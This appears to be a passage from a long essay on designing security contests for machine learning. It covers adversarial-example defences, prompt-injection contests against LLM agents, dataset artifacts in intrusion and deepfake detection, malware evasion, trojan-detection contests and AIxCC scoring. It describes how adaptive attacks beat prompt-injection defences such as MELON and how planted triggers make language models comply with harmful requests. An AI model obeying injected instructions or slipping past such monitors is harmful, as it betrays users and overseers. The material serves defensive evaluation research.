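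A defence can mask the gradient by including a step that has none, such as rounding each colour to one of a few values. It can also add randomness, so that the gradient changes direction each time, or pass the image through so many calculations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or becomes enormous.

Athalye and colleagues found ways round all of these. They dealt with randomness by averaging, as with the resizing defence. For a step without a gradient, they ran the real defence forwards to get its output but calculated the gradient from a smooth approximation. For example, if the step was meant to return nearly the same image, they calculated the gradient as if it returned the image unchanged. The resulting direction is slightly wrong, but it is good enough over many attack steps.

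"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested nine defences that claimed to resist white-box attacks and had been accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, using only the powers that each defence's own paper allowed the attacker.

A contest can make masking look like robustness if its attackers rely on standard tools. Athalye and colleagues list warning signs that an organiser could check for:

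- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- Transfer attacks do better than attacks with full access.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where following the gradient finds none.
- Allowing much larger changes doesn't help the attacker, or unlimited changes still don't bring accuracy down to zero.

The designers' own results for thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences, contained such a warning sign. Combined with adversarial training, the defence kept 80% accuracy against their white-box attack but only 67% against transfer attacks, although an attacker with full access to the model should never do worse than one without it. The new attack reduced accuracy to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

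The winning denoiser, by contrast, had a usable gradient, so an off-the-shelf attack worked on the first attempt. It had done well in the contest because the attackers didn't know it was there.

### Why the winning attack carried over

The Tsinghua team also won both attack tracks, and that technique did carry over. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) describes a dilemma in transfer attacks. An attack that takes one large step has only a rough estimate of the right direction, so it often fails even on the model used to develop it. Taking many small steps almost always works on that model, but the attack then tends to exploit peculiarities that other models don't share.

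Their solution was to carry over part of the direction from earlier steps, so that the attack would keep going in directions that helped repeatedly:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu\,g_t+\frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\lVert\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\rVert_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

Here *J* is the classifier's error, *g* is the accumulated direction, *μ* sets how much of the previous *g* to keep at each step, and *α* is the step size. Setting *μ* to zero gives the ordinary many-step attack.

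In one experiment, attacks developed on the Inception v3 classifier also fooled Inception v4. The one-step attack succeeded on 28% of images, the ordinary many-step attack on 23% and the momentum attack on 49%. The non-targeted contest entry was developed on eight models at once, because an image that fools several models is more likely to fool another. The entry fooled the defences 78% of the time on average, compared with 35% for the organisers' best baseline.

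Dong and colleagues hoped the method would become a benchmark, and it became a standard baseline in research on transfer attacks. The contest tested it under much the same conditions as later research did, against unknown models that attackers could not query.

The targeted attack depended more on the conditions of the contest. The team had not seen targeted attacks transfer between models, so they attacked several commonly used models directly. Their attack won, producing the intended wrong label 40% of the time, probably because many defenders had built their entries on those public models.

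### AutoAttack, RobustBench and a contest that stalled

After 2018, researchers who proposed a defence had to provide much more evidence that it worked. AutoAttack, released in 2020, made a reasonably strong test easy to run. It combines several white-box and black-box attacks and needs no tuning for each defence. In a large study using AutoAttack, almost all the accuracy figures were lower than those the defences' designers had reported.

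RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences with AutoAttack. It excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation loop on each input, since both can mask gradients and make a standard attack fail. This rule would have excluded the 2017 runner-up. RobustBench also accepts results from better attacks and lists each defence's lowest known accuracy.

In April 2026 the best entry for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, classified 93.7% of unaltered images correctly and 73.7% under attack, with colour changes of up to 8. Another entry had scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, the standard test, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to its design cut that to 73.1%. AutoAttack had therefore overstated that entry's accuracy by about two percentage points, whereas the 2017 winner collapsed completely. Even after years of work on this small problem with a precisely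 defined limit, a well-informed attacker can still fool the best model on about a quarter of images. On the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, RobustBench's best figure under attack was 42.7%.

Contest organisers also tried to give attackers more information. The 2018 successor to the NIPS contest scored attacks against the five best defences at the time and updated that group every two weeks, according to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge Untargeted Attack Track*.

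*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a much harder contest. Defenders would build a model that told birds from bicycles and could decline to answer when unsure. Attackers would get its code and trained weights and could submit any picture, as long as human judges agreed unanimously on what it showed. One confident mistake would break the defence. Half the prize money would go to the first defence that survived 90 days.

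The rules let attackers move last and paid defenders whose models held out, as a defence contest should. But the contest appears never to have started. The organisers first ran a warm-up with three fixed types of attack and planned to open the full contest once someone had beaten all three. A team submitted a model with perfect scores in December 2019. The contest's code repository, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, says that the organisers were checking this entry and preparing to launch, and Good First Issue's *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* dates the last change to the code to September 2020. Brown and colleagues had expected the warm-up to attract defences tailored to its fixed attacks, so a perfect score there is weak evidence of how the model would have done in the full contest.

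### Contests over defences for language models

When researchers began defending language models, many went back to testing against fixed lists of known attacks. Several contests have since let people attack such defences after their designs were final.

The 2024 SaTML conference, on secure and trustworthy machine learning, held a capture-the-flag contest in two phases. The flag was a secret string in a language model's instructions. Teams first wrote further instructions and output filters to stop the model from revealing it. They then chatted with models protected by other teams' defences and tried to extract the secrets. In more than 137,000 conversations, they broke every defence at least once.

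In Microsoft's LLMail-Inject, which opened in December 2024, participants sent emails containing prompt injections to a simulated email assistant. The injections had to get past a defence and make the assistant send a message that its user hadn't asked for. The organisers supplied the defences and told participants what they were. The contest collected 208,095 distinct attacks from 839 participants. It had no defending contestants, so it could test existing defences but gave nobody a reason to invent better ones.

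*The Attacker Moves Second* reports a human contest as well as the adapted attacks on 12 defences described earlier. Nasr and colleagues recruited more than 500 people, offered $20,000 in prizes and set 40 challenges with ten models and five defences. Participants attacked AI agents with prompt injections and could see how the agents reacted. Each success earned 5,000 points minus the length of the injected text, to encourage participants to keep improving their attacks. They didn't know which models they were attacking or that some had extra defences, but together they beat every challenge.

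The contest is another example of how average success rates can mislead. One defence, MELON, runs an agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with an instruction to summarise what the agent has read. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON treats the action as caused by the text. With one version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attack success rate per submitted text was 11.1% without MELON and 0.4% with it. Participants still beat the defence, however, and a real attacker may need only one success. The averages are also noisy. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a filter called PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it. This is more likely because different people, with different skill and persistence, attacked the two versions than because the filter made the model easier to attack.

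### How the automated attacks adapted

The automated attacks in the same study follow a loop much like a person's. They propose a text, try it on the defended system, score the result, keep the most promising texts and alter them. Nasr and colleagues used this loop on defences that work in quite different ways:

- Some add instructions that mark untrusted text or repeat the user's request. Success against one of these, Spotlighting, was as low as 1% with a fixed list of attacks and above 95% with the adapted search.
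- Some train the model on examples of attacks. Success against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% to 96%.
- Some use a separate model to filter out suspicious text. The most resistant filter, PIGuard, still let the search succeed in 71% of scenarios when it protected Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.
- Some, including MELON, run a hidden test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

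The before-and-after figures somewhat exaggerate the effect of adaptation, because the fixed attacks had one try per scenario, while the search had up to 800 and counted as successful if any of them worked. But successful searches usually needed far fewer tries, with a median between 13 and 110 depending on the model and defence.

Automated search was also weaker than the human participants combined. On 29 scenarios that both had attempted, the participants together succeeded in all 29 and the search in 69%, though the search beat two of the three people who had tried every one. Against GPT-5 Mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, the search's success rate ranged from 47% to 81% across the defences tested. Nasr and colleagues believe that more attempts would have raised those figures, which is plausible, but they didn't test this for GPT-5 Mini.

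An organiser should use both automated attacks and human attackers. Automated attacks are repeatable and test every defence in the same way, while people find attacks that automated search misses.

### Is full knowledge realistic?

Liao and colleagues argue that white-box attacks are less likely in practice, so defenders should care more about black-box ones. They have a point, since a company that offers a model over the internet doesn't have to publish its weights, and most attackers will never see them. A contest that gives attackers full knowledge of the system could reject a defence that would have worked well for years.

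But the 2017 winner had hidden much more than its weights. Athalye and Carlini point out that even a black-box attacker normally knows which defence is in use and lacks only its exact parameters. In their experience, defences that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box ones too.

The attacks on MELON directly measure how much secrecy helps a defence. Without information about the defence, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios with one model. When the attacker knew how MELON worked, it quickly found instructions that took effect only outside the summarising run, and success rose to 95%. Secrecy helped a little, but not enough to make the defence safe. The human contest suggests the same, since its participants succeeded without knowing that they faced a defence.

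Athalye and colleagues sensibly suggest that attackers should at least know the model's architecture and how its designers trained it, and be able to query it. An organiser can keep the weights secret if a real defender would. The organiser can also keep secret the random choices a defence makes while running, as long as attackers know how it makes them.

Limits on computing power are harder to justify. The NIPS contest allowed 500 seconds for each batch of 100 images, to keep down the organisers' costs, and the winning non-targeted attack typically used 423 seconds. Real attackers can let their programs run longer. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence may rely on an attack needing too much computation, as encryption does, but only if the amount needed is beyond current technology, which rules out defences that can be broken in a few days on rented processors.

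A stronger objection is that real attackers may not get hundreds of attempts, because the defender would notice and block them. This is true of some systems. An organiser can include detection and blocking in the defence and let attackers try to avoid them, instead of setting an arbitrary limit on attempts.

### Defences that have held up

The clearest success is a stronger form of adversarial training, which generates new attacks on the current model throughout training. In effect, the attacker responds to the latest version of the model thousands of times before training ends. The organisers' 2017 baseline also used adversarial training, but some of its adversarial examples came from other models, and one attack reduced its accuracy to 1.9%.

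In 2018, Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for adversarial training. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with colour changes of about 8, while most of the other defences they tested fell to between 0% and 9% at similar limits. Researchers have kept improving it, and the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench in 2026 is an adversarially trained model. However, it protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, so a model that resists small colour changes may still fail if someone rotates the picture.

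For language models, the more promising defences restrict what the agent can do instead of trying to recognise attacks. In a plan-then-execute design, the agent chooses its actions using only the user's request, before it reads any outside text. If the user asks for a summary of today's emails, the plan has no step for sending an email, and an injected instruction can't add one. CaMeL, published in 2025, is one such system.

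Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their tests because the attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios. That is good evidence for the principle, but the researchers didn't try an adaptive attack on the designs. Several of them had helped to design CaMeL. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that such designs work only for some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. An agent can't plan in advance if the user asks it to do whatever the latest email from a colleague requires. A fixed plan also doesn't by itself stop false information in a document from ending up in an action that the plan allows. The researchers recommend testing these defences on tasks where the agent's next action has to depend on what it reads, and a contest would be a good place to do that.

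### Judging these techniques by the four questions

The 2017 winner fails against informed opponents, so the other three questions hardly matter. The momentum attack does well on all of them by research standards. It works on models its designers didn't build, other researchers use it, and it remained a useful baseline for years after the contest.

Of the defences discussed here, adversarial training has the best record against attackers who know how it works, and it has lasted since 2018. The evidence that it works outside research is much weaker, because the tests use small, standard images and attackers who obey a limit on how much they change the colours. There is a strong argument for plan-then-execute designs, but they don't yet have a comparable record of withstanding attacks. Whether people adopt them will probably depend on how much they reduce an agent's usefulness.

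For an organiser, the order of moves matters more than the number of entrants. The 2017 contest ran 156 attack programs and still missed a weakness that two researchers found with a standard method, because the attackers could not adapt their programs to the winning defence. Defenders should finish their defences first, and attackers should then get the design, query access and enough time to use both. Defenders can have another turn to repair the weaknesses that attackers find, but the repaired version needs a new round of attacks before anyone reports a score for it.

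## Building test cases without accidental clues

A contest to detect attacks, fakes or malicious files needs both malicious and harmless examples, and the organiser usually has to make some of them. Real attacks are scarce, real network traffic is private, and often nobody knows for certain which real examples are malicious. If the organiser makes the two kinds in different ways, a detector can learn to detect that difference instead of the attack.

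### A simulated Air Force base

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared intrusion detectors for DARPA in 1998 and 1999. Traffic from a real network could include private emails and passwords, so the laboratory simulated the traffic of an Air Force base and launched attacks on a few real machines inside the simulation. In 1999, eight organisations received three weeks of traffic to develop their systems. Three months later they received two more weeks, containing 201 attacks. The laboratory ranked 18 systems by the share of attacks they found, counting only the kinds each system was meant to find and allowing about ten false alarms a day. The best four found 40% to 55% of these attacks.

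KDD Cup 1999, a contest at a data-mining conference, also built its data from the 1998 traffic. The data described each network connection by 41 features, such as the number of failed logins. Contestants had to sort the connections into normal traffic and four kinds of attack, and some errors carried larger penalties than others. For example, the penalty for labelling a remote break-in as normal was 4 points, compared with 1 for labelling normal traffic as a probe.

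Pfahringer won with a mixture of bagging, which trains many classifiers on random samples and lets them vote, and boosting, which makes later classifiers concentrate on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. He adjusted the sampling to emphasise rare attacks that were expensive to misclassify. For each connection *x*, he then chose the label with the lowest expected cost:

$$\hat{y}(x)=\arg\min_i \sum_j P(j\mid x)\,C(j,i)$$

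Here *P(j|x)* is the estimated probability that the connection belongs to class *j*, and *C(j,i)* is the cost of labelling a connection of class *j* as class *i*. Suppose a connection has a 60% chance of being normal and a 40% chance of being a remote break-in. The expected cost is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for labelling it normal and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for labelling it a break-in, so the method reports a break-in.

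*Results of the KDD'99 Classifier Learning Contest* (Elkan, 1999) compares the winner with an entry that used one of the simplest methods available, which was to give each connection the label of the most similar training example.

| | Winner | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic labelled correctly | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Probes | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Denial of service | 97.1% | 97.3% |
| Ordinary user taking full control | 13.2% | 3.5% |
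| Remote break-in | 8.4% | 0.6% |
| Average cost (lower is better) | 0.2331 | 0.2523 |

The simple method came ninth of 24, and only six entries beat it by a statistically significant margin. The winner did better mainly on remote break-ins, but it still labelled 90% of them as normal traffic. It could win anyway because denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system, made up about 74% of the test records.

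### A detector that reads one byte

In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh pointed out that Lincoln Laboratory had published no evidence that its simulated traffic would set off false alarms at a realistic rate. This mattered because the results depended on false alarms as much as on detections. Real networks carry a lot of odd but harmless traffic, such as malformed packets and sudden floods from badly written software, and the laboratory did not seem to have included any. Traffic on the simulated base was also suspiciously light, averaging between 9 and 51 kilobits per second on four days that McHugh checked, compared with about 500 for one university building with around 100 workstations. Most attacks hit a handful of machines, so a developer could have cut false alarms by ignoring all the others, though McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing this.

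McHugh relied mostly on published descriptions. In *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (2003), Mahoney and Chan tested the data itself by building a detector that "could not possibly work". It read a single byte of each packet that opened a connection. During training it recorded which of the byte's 256 possible values occurred, and afterwards it raised an alarm at any new value.

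This detector found 79 of 177 attacks (45%), with 43 false alarms, when it read the third byte of the sender's address. That was about as good as the leading systems in the original evaluation. After Mahoney and Chan mixed in an equal duration of real traffic from a university server, the detector found no attacks.

In the simulated background traffic, only 29 remote addresses opened connections, compared with 24,924 in the real server's traffic. A public web server receives connections from strangers all the time, so an unfamiliar address is normally weak evidence of an attack, but in the simulation it was an excellent clue. Another clue was the packet's time-to-live value, a counter that each router lowers by one. In many attacks this value was one lower than in the background traffic, probably because the laboratory had generated the two on different physical machines.

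Mahoney and Chan had built four more serious detectors using this data, and they retested all four. They counted a detection as legitimate if the clue was related to the attack. For instance, an unusual sender address is a legitimate clue to an attack that forges addresses, but not to an attack on a public web server. The table shows how many attacks each detector found when allowed 100 false alarms, with the number of legitimate detections in brackets.

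| Detector | Simulated traffic | Simulated and real traffic mixed |
|---|---|---|
| PHAD | 51 (31) | 23 (19) |
| ALAD | 47 (16) | 12 (10) |
| LERAD | 87 (49) | 30 (25) |
| NETAD | 128 (61) | 41 (27) |

The real traffic came from one server and probably contained some unlabelled attacks, so the exact size of the fall in detections is uncertain. But most of the detections that disappeared had made no sense, as one would expect if the clues had come from the simulation.

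### Why researchers kept using the data

Duplicate records were a further problem in the KDD Cup data. *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues, 2009) found that 78% of the training records and 75% of the test records were duplicates. A method's score could therefore rise or fall a lot depending on how it classified one common record. One classifier in the paper scored only 65% on the full test set, largely because it misclassified a single very frequent record.

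They also trained seven standard methods three times each, without tuning. All 21 classifiers correctly labelled 98% of the training records and about 87% of the test records. Many papers had taken their test examples from the training file, so an accuracy of 98% was little evidence of a good method.

Tavallaee and colleagues removed the duplicates, kept a larger share of the difficult records and released the result as NSL-KDD. They argued that the clues Mahoney and Chan had found did not affect it, because none of the 41 features used them. Brugger (2007), in *KDD Cup '99 dataset (Network Intrusion) considered harmful*, had asked researchers to stop using the KDD Cup data altogether. Tavallaee and colleagues seem right about those clues. But they conceded that some of McHugh's criticisms still applied, and removing duplicates can't make simulated traffic realistic.

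Brugger said that security reviewers would already reject a paper based only on the DARPA data, while data-mining researchers kept using the KDD Cup version. *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion* (2024) found that 66% of 39 intrusion-detection studies from 2017 to 2020 still used the KDD Cup data or NSL-KDD. NSL-KDD remained among the three most common datasets in the papers reviewed by *Temporal Analysis Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025).

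Papers at leading security conferences had largely stopped using NSL-KDD and the original KDD Cup 99 dataset. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) found only three uses of NSL-KDD and one of the original at these conferences between 2020 and 2023. *Few-Shot Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) lists NSL-KDD among the least-used datasets in a narrower field, detection from very few examples.

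Brugger thought researchers used the KDD Cup data for lack of anything better. That is now a weaker excuse, because Goldschmidt and Chudá reviewed 89 public datasets and concluded that many researchers don't know about the alternatives. Most of these alternatives also contain traffic from laboratory networks, so a newer dataset is not necessarily sounder. An organiser who releases contest data should expect people to use it for decades and should list its known faults on the download page, as Brugger asked the hosts of the KDD Cup data to do.

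### Deepfake detectors on videos from the internet

Facebook and its partners launched the Deepfake Detection Challenge in December 2019, with $1 million in prizes. Contestants had to detect videos in which software had replaced one person's face with another's. The organisers filmed paid actors and made 100,000 fake clips for training, according to *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020). The public leaderboard used 4,000 clips of other actors, including fakes made by a method absent from the training set.

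The organisers based the final ranking on 10,000 hidden clips. Half came from the same production process, with new actors and some new kinds of alteration. The other half were real and fake videos from the internet, so the organisers could test the detectors on videos not made for the contest.

They scored entries by log loss:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[y_k\ln p_k+(1-y_k)\ln(1-p_k)\big]$$

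Here *y<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if clip *k* is fake and 0 if it is real, and *p<sub>k</sub>* is the detector's reported probability that the clip is fake. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score a lot. A detector that answers 50% every time scores about 0.69.

| Final rank | Entry | Public leaderboard rank | Loss on contest-made clips | Loss on internet clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
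| 1 | Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 0.198 | 0.661 |
| 2 | WM | 37 | 0.179 | 0.681 |
| 3 | NTechLab | 6 | 0.170 | 0.704 |
| 4 | Eighteen Years Old | 10 | 0.188 | 0.683 |
| 5 | The Medics | 17 | 0.216 | 0.662 |

All five did well on clips made for the contest, but on internet clips they did little or no better than predicting 50% for every clip. NTechLab had the lowest loss of the five on the contest clips and the highest on the internet clips.

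The detectors had still learned something useful. Given a random real clip and a random fake clip from the internet, the best detector scored the fake higher about 73% of the time. Dolhansky and colleagues take this as evidence that training on the contest data generalises to real deepfakes. It does to a limited extent, but the predicted probabilities were far too confident to rely on.

The fall in accuracy from 82.56% to 65.18% that people often use to summarise the contest compares two different entries. Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) gives 82.56% as the best result on the public data, where the eventual winner ranked fourth, and 65.18% as the winner's accuracy on the hidden clips. The two figures may also use different measures, since another Meta AI page (2020) describes the 82.56% as average precision. The losses in the table are a better comparison because they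 show the same detectors on both kinds of video.

The organisers also set a trap by putting the logos of deepfake YouTube channels on real videos only. A detector that had learned to associate the logos with fakes, by training on YouTube videos that the rules didn't allow, would mistake these real videos for fakes.

Later work found similar weaknesses. Most detectors in a 2022 contest were more likely to miss a fake than to flag a real video as fake, and *DFGC 2022* (2022) attributes this to types of fake they had not seen. Chandra and colleagues (2025) built a test called *Deepfake-Eval-2024* using deepfakes that circulated online in 2024. The leading open detectors' scores on a standard ranking measure were 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts.

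*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) reports that the organisers checked the best entries on a second, private test set and found no major changes in the ranking. This is good evidence that nobody had tuned an entry to the public test set, but it doesn't show whether the detectors work on fakes from sources the organisers did not use.

### Malware with harmless content added

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition let attackers look directly for accidental clues. Several security companies ran it from 2019 to 2022, with Microsoft among the later organisers. In 2019, contestants received 50 malicious Windows programs and three machine-learning detectors that inspected files without running them. They had to alter each program until the detectors classified it as harmless, without changing what it did when run.

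Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues got all 50 programs past all three detectors. They moved the malicious code into a part of the file that normally holds resources such as images, and added other data around it. The programs behaved as before, but their files now contained more of the content that the detectors had learned to associate with harmless files.

The 2020 contest added defending teams, and attackers could query the defences but not see inside them. Ceschin and Botacin's team again got past all the defences. Detectors that counted the system functions listed in a program were vulnerable to listed functions that it never used. Detectors that read the raw bytes missed malicious code that the team had encoded inside another program. Another contestant's write-up, cited in *Against All Odds* (2020), describes bypassing the detectors by adding digital signatures to the files. *Against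 All Odds* describes the winning defence, which combined several kinds of detector so that one trick was less likely to fool them all.

Ceschin and Botacin's altered files from 2019 also got past some commercial antivirus engines that had detected the originals. That year, outside the contest, the security company Skylight added text from a video game to malicious files and got most of them past Cylance, a commercial product that relied heavily on machine learning.

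Antivirus software usually also watches what a program does when it runs. The contests left that part out, so these results don't show that a company using such a product would have been infected. An organiser who wants to draw conclusions about whole products has to let the products run the files. The later contests added phishing pages as a target in 2021 and face recognition in 2022.

### Backdoors that organisers planted in models

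A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour that a particular input, called the trigger, sets off. Nobody has a large collection of models that real attackers have secretly altered, so organisers have to plant the backdoors themselves. They must then worry about every difference between the altered models and the clean ones.

In the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, contestants had to tell clean image classifiers from ones with backdoors. Contestants in a separate track designed backdoors to be hard to detect. This second track was sensible because a detector that works only on the organiser's usual backdoors may fail once someone tries to hide one.

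The 2023 edition used language models with 1,000 planted triggers. Organisers gave contestants the outputs that the triggers were supposed to produce and asked them to find the triggers. Contestants found plenty of text that produced the right outputs, but most of it was not the planted triggers. Maloyan and colleagues (2024) report that the best methods scored about 0.16 on recovering the original triggers. Picking random sentences that resembled the published examples did about as well. Without that comparison, readers of the leaderboard could have concluded that the methods had recovered some of the triggers.

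For a contest at the 2024 SaTML conference, organizers planted a different trigger in each of five language models. Adding the trigger to a harmful request made the model comply. All five models came from the same original, so some contestants compared the numbers that each model stored for each word or word fragment. Fragments in a model's trigger had appeared often in its altered training data, so their numbers had changed unusually. This gave the contestants a short list of fragments to try in different combinations.

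Someone who downloads a single suspicious model normally has no related models to compare it with. The organisers recognised this problem and suggested that future research look for methods that don't need a comparable model without the trigger. Comparing models could still help a company that has kept earlier versions of its own model.

TrojAI, a multi-year programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, ran the longest series of these tests. NIST tested detectors on hidden models in successive rounds, starting with image classifiers and moving to other kinds of model, including language models. The two main approaches described in the programme's final report are analysing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and searching for an input that behaves like a trigger.

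A weight-based detector usually needs many examples of clean and altered models, and if one organiser made them all, the detector may learn to recognise that organiser's training process. Searching for triggers avoids this problem, but the report found that clean models can have "natural" trojans, which are inputs that act like triggers although nobody planted them. Finding such an input reveals a real weakness in the model but doesn't show that anyone tampered with it.

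### Four checks for an organiser

Before publishing any data, the organiser should try to solve the task with methods that ought to fail, such as a classifier that sees only file sizes and timestamps, one that reads a single feature, or one that copies the label of the nearest training example. Running Mahoney and Chan's detector before the first evaluation would have exposed the accidental clues in the DARPA data. A nearest-neighbour test would have shown that most KDD Cup records were too easy, and random sentences would have given the 2023 trigger contest a realistic baseline. Some attacks are obvious, so a good score from a trivial method doesn't prove that the data is faulty. The organiser has to check which clue the method used and whether an attacker could remove it without spoiling the attack.

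It also helps to vary how the examples are made, and to put malicious and harmless ones through the same process. If Lincoln Laboratory had sent both kinds of traffic from the same machines, the time-to-live clue would probably have disappeared. In a backdoor contest, the organiser should start from many unrelated models and give the clean ones the same kind of extra training as the altered ones, but with harmless data. The SaTML contestants would have had no related models to compare if the organiser had started from unrelated ones. Variation can't remove clues that run through all the organiser's examples, such as the shortage of strange addresses in the DARPA simulation.

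To catch entries that rely on accidental clues, the organiser needs to hold out whole sources. If a contest has videos from five places, the final test should include places that contributed nothing to the training data. The Deepfake Detection Challenge did this with its internet clips. A random split of the contest-made videos would have almost completely hidden the detectors' weakness on unfamiliar sources. The same check would have caught the Android malware detector described earlier, which had partly learned to recognise Google's app store. The organiser should publish the score for each source separately, because good results on familiar data can hide bad ones elsewhere in an average. Ideally, outsiders can repeat the test, but Dolhansky and colleagues planned to release only the contest-made half of the deepfake challenge's hidden clips.

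Finally, the organiser should set aside money to collect another test set about a year after the contest and run the winning entries on it unchanged. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* used a similar test to show how poorly deepfake detectors performed on newer fakes. Testing the KDD Cup entries on fresh traffic from several real networks in 2000 would have given researchers a reason to move on from the contest's dataset much sooner. Labelling the new examples is expensive, and some labels will be wrong. A few hundred carefully checked examples would still be enough to reveal a collapse in performance like the one on internet videos, though not to rank entries with similar scores.

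### How the detectors and attacks fare on the four questions

The intrusion detectors did badly as soon as researchers added traffic from a real network, so their resistance to informed opponents hardly matters. An attacker who knew about the time-to-live clue could also have adjusted the value easily. The datasets lasted much longer than the winning methods. Goldschmidt and Chudá note that only a fraction of network security teams relied on machine learning in the early 2020s, despite all the research.

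The winning deepfake detectors had some success on videos from outside the competition, but newer fakes have defeated many later detectors. There is very little evidence of how well backdoor detectors work on models that a real attacker altered, so the second question remains open. Methods that need sibling models could be useful to developers who have such models, and someone should test the methods in that setting.

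The malware attacks have the strongest record. Adding harmless content to malware still worked against new detectors a year later, when the defenders knew what to expect, and it worked against some commercial products. An organiser can apply this result by letting attackers alter the test cases before the final scoring. A detector should not earn points for spotting a clue that attackers can remove without breaking the attack.

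## Scoring whole systems: the AI Cyber Challenge

A detector does one job, so its score is fairly easy to interpret if the test data is sound. A system that has to find flaws, prove they are real, repair them and keep running for days can fail at any of these jobs, and its total score doesn't show which. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, held from 2023 to 2025, tested systems of this kind and is well documented. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the code of all seven finalists and the organisers' database. They credit the win more to reliability than to better techniques. Some of them helped organise the contest, and others were on the winning team, so crediting its techniques would have been more flattering to them.

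### Real software with planted flaws

DARPA ran the contest with ARPA-H, the US health research agency. DARPA wanted cyber reasoning systems that used language models to secure open-source software. Contestants therefore worked on real source code instead of the Cyber Grand Challenge's miniature programs. A semifinal in August 2024 reduced 42 teams to seven, and each finalist received $2 million to prepare, according to Trail of Bits (2025). The final began on 26 June 2025 and ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each system could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The top three prizes were $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

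Zhang and colleagues count 48 scored challenges, built from 14 C projects and 10 Java projects. The smallest project had 16,000 lines of code, and the largest, the network analyser Wireshark, had 4.9 million. Systems had to search the whole program in 16 challenges, and in the other 32 they had to look for flaws that a particular code change had introduced or exposed. The organisers planted 63 flaws. Eight challenges had no planted flaw, but systems could also score by finding real ones.

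Every scored project came with harnesses, small programs that pass an input to one part of the software. A flaw counted only if an input sent through a harness reliably crashed the program. This rule let the organisers check flaws in real software automatically, but it excluded any flaw that did not trigger the crash detectors.

Planting flaws in public software leaves a clue, because anyone who compares the contest's copy with the public one can see what the organisers changed. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) prohibited such comparisons and any attempt to recognise the organisers' coding style. A ban is weaker than removing the clue, but DARPA also required the teams to publish their systems, so outsiders could check whether they followed the rules.

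The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand and modelled them on old ones. They avoided reusing the old flaws because a language model might have seen them in training. Some of the new flaws were unsubtle. In curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the organisers added made-up protocols with simple errors. In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), curl's maintainer found these flaws straightforward and thought future contests should make them harder. Zhang and colleagues also mention planted back doors labelled "flag" that a patch could simply delete.

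### What each submission was worth

Systems could submit four things:

| Submission | Points at full value |
|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability: an input that crashes the program | 2 |
| Patch: a code change that removes the flaw and passes the project's tests | 6 |
| Assessment: a judgement on whether an alert from a code-scanning tool is correct | 1 |
| Bundle: a statement of which proof, patch and alert concern the same flaw | Up to 7, or a deduction if wrong |

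The score for a proof, patch or assessment fell steadily over time, reaching half its initial value at the deadline. A patch also had to prevent a crash on every input that any team or the organisers had used to trigger that flaw. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) explains that this requirement encouraged teams to repair the underlying flaw instead of filtering out one particular input.

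Bundling a proof with its matching patch earned a bonus of half their combined value, and matching them to an alert added 3 points. Every team generated patches from proofs, so the teams usually already knew which ones belonged together. Bundle points were therefore mostly a bonus for patching a flaw that the system had also proved. They made up 136 of the winner's 393 points. The teams got 91 of 99 bundles right, and seven of the eight failures came from bad patches.

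DARPA then multiplied the points for each challenge by an accuracy multiplier:

$$M = 1-(1-r)^4$$

Here *r* is the number of accurate submissions in that challenge divided by the number of accurate and inaccurate ones together.

| Accuracy *r* | Multiplier *M* |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9999 |
| 50% | 0.94 |
| 40% | 0.87 |
| 25% | 0.68 |
| 10% | 0.34 |

A proof that didn't crash the program counted as inaccurate, and so did a patch that fixed nothing or duplicated another patch. Duplicate proofs did not count against a team. Patches that compiled but failed the project's tests didn't either, because developers normally revise a patch after a failed test.

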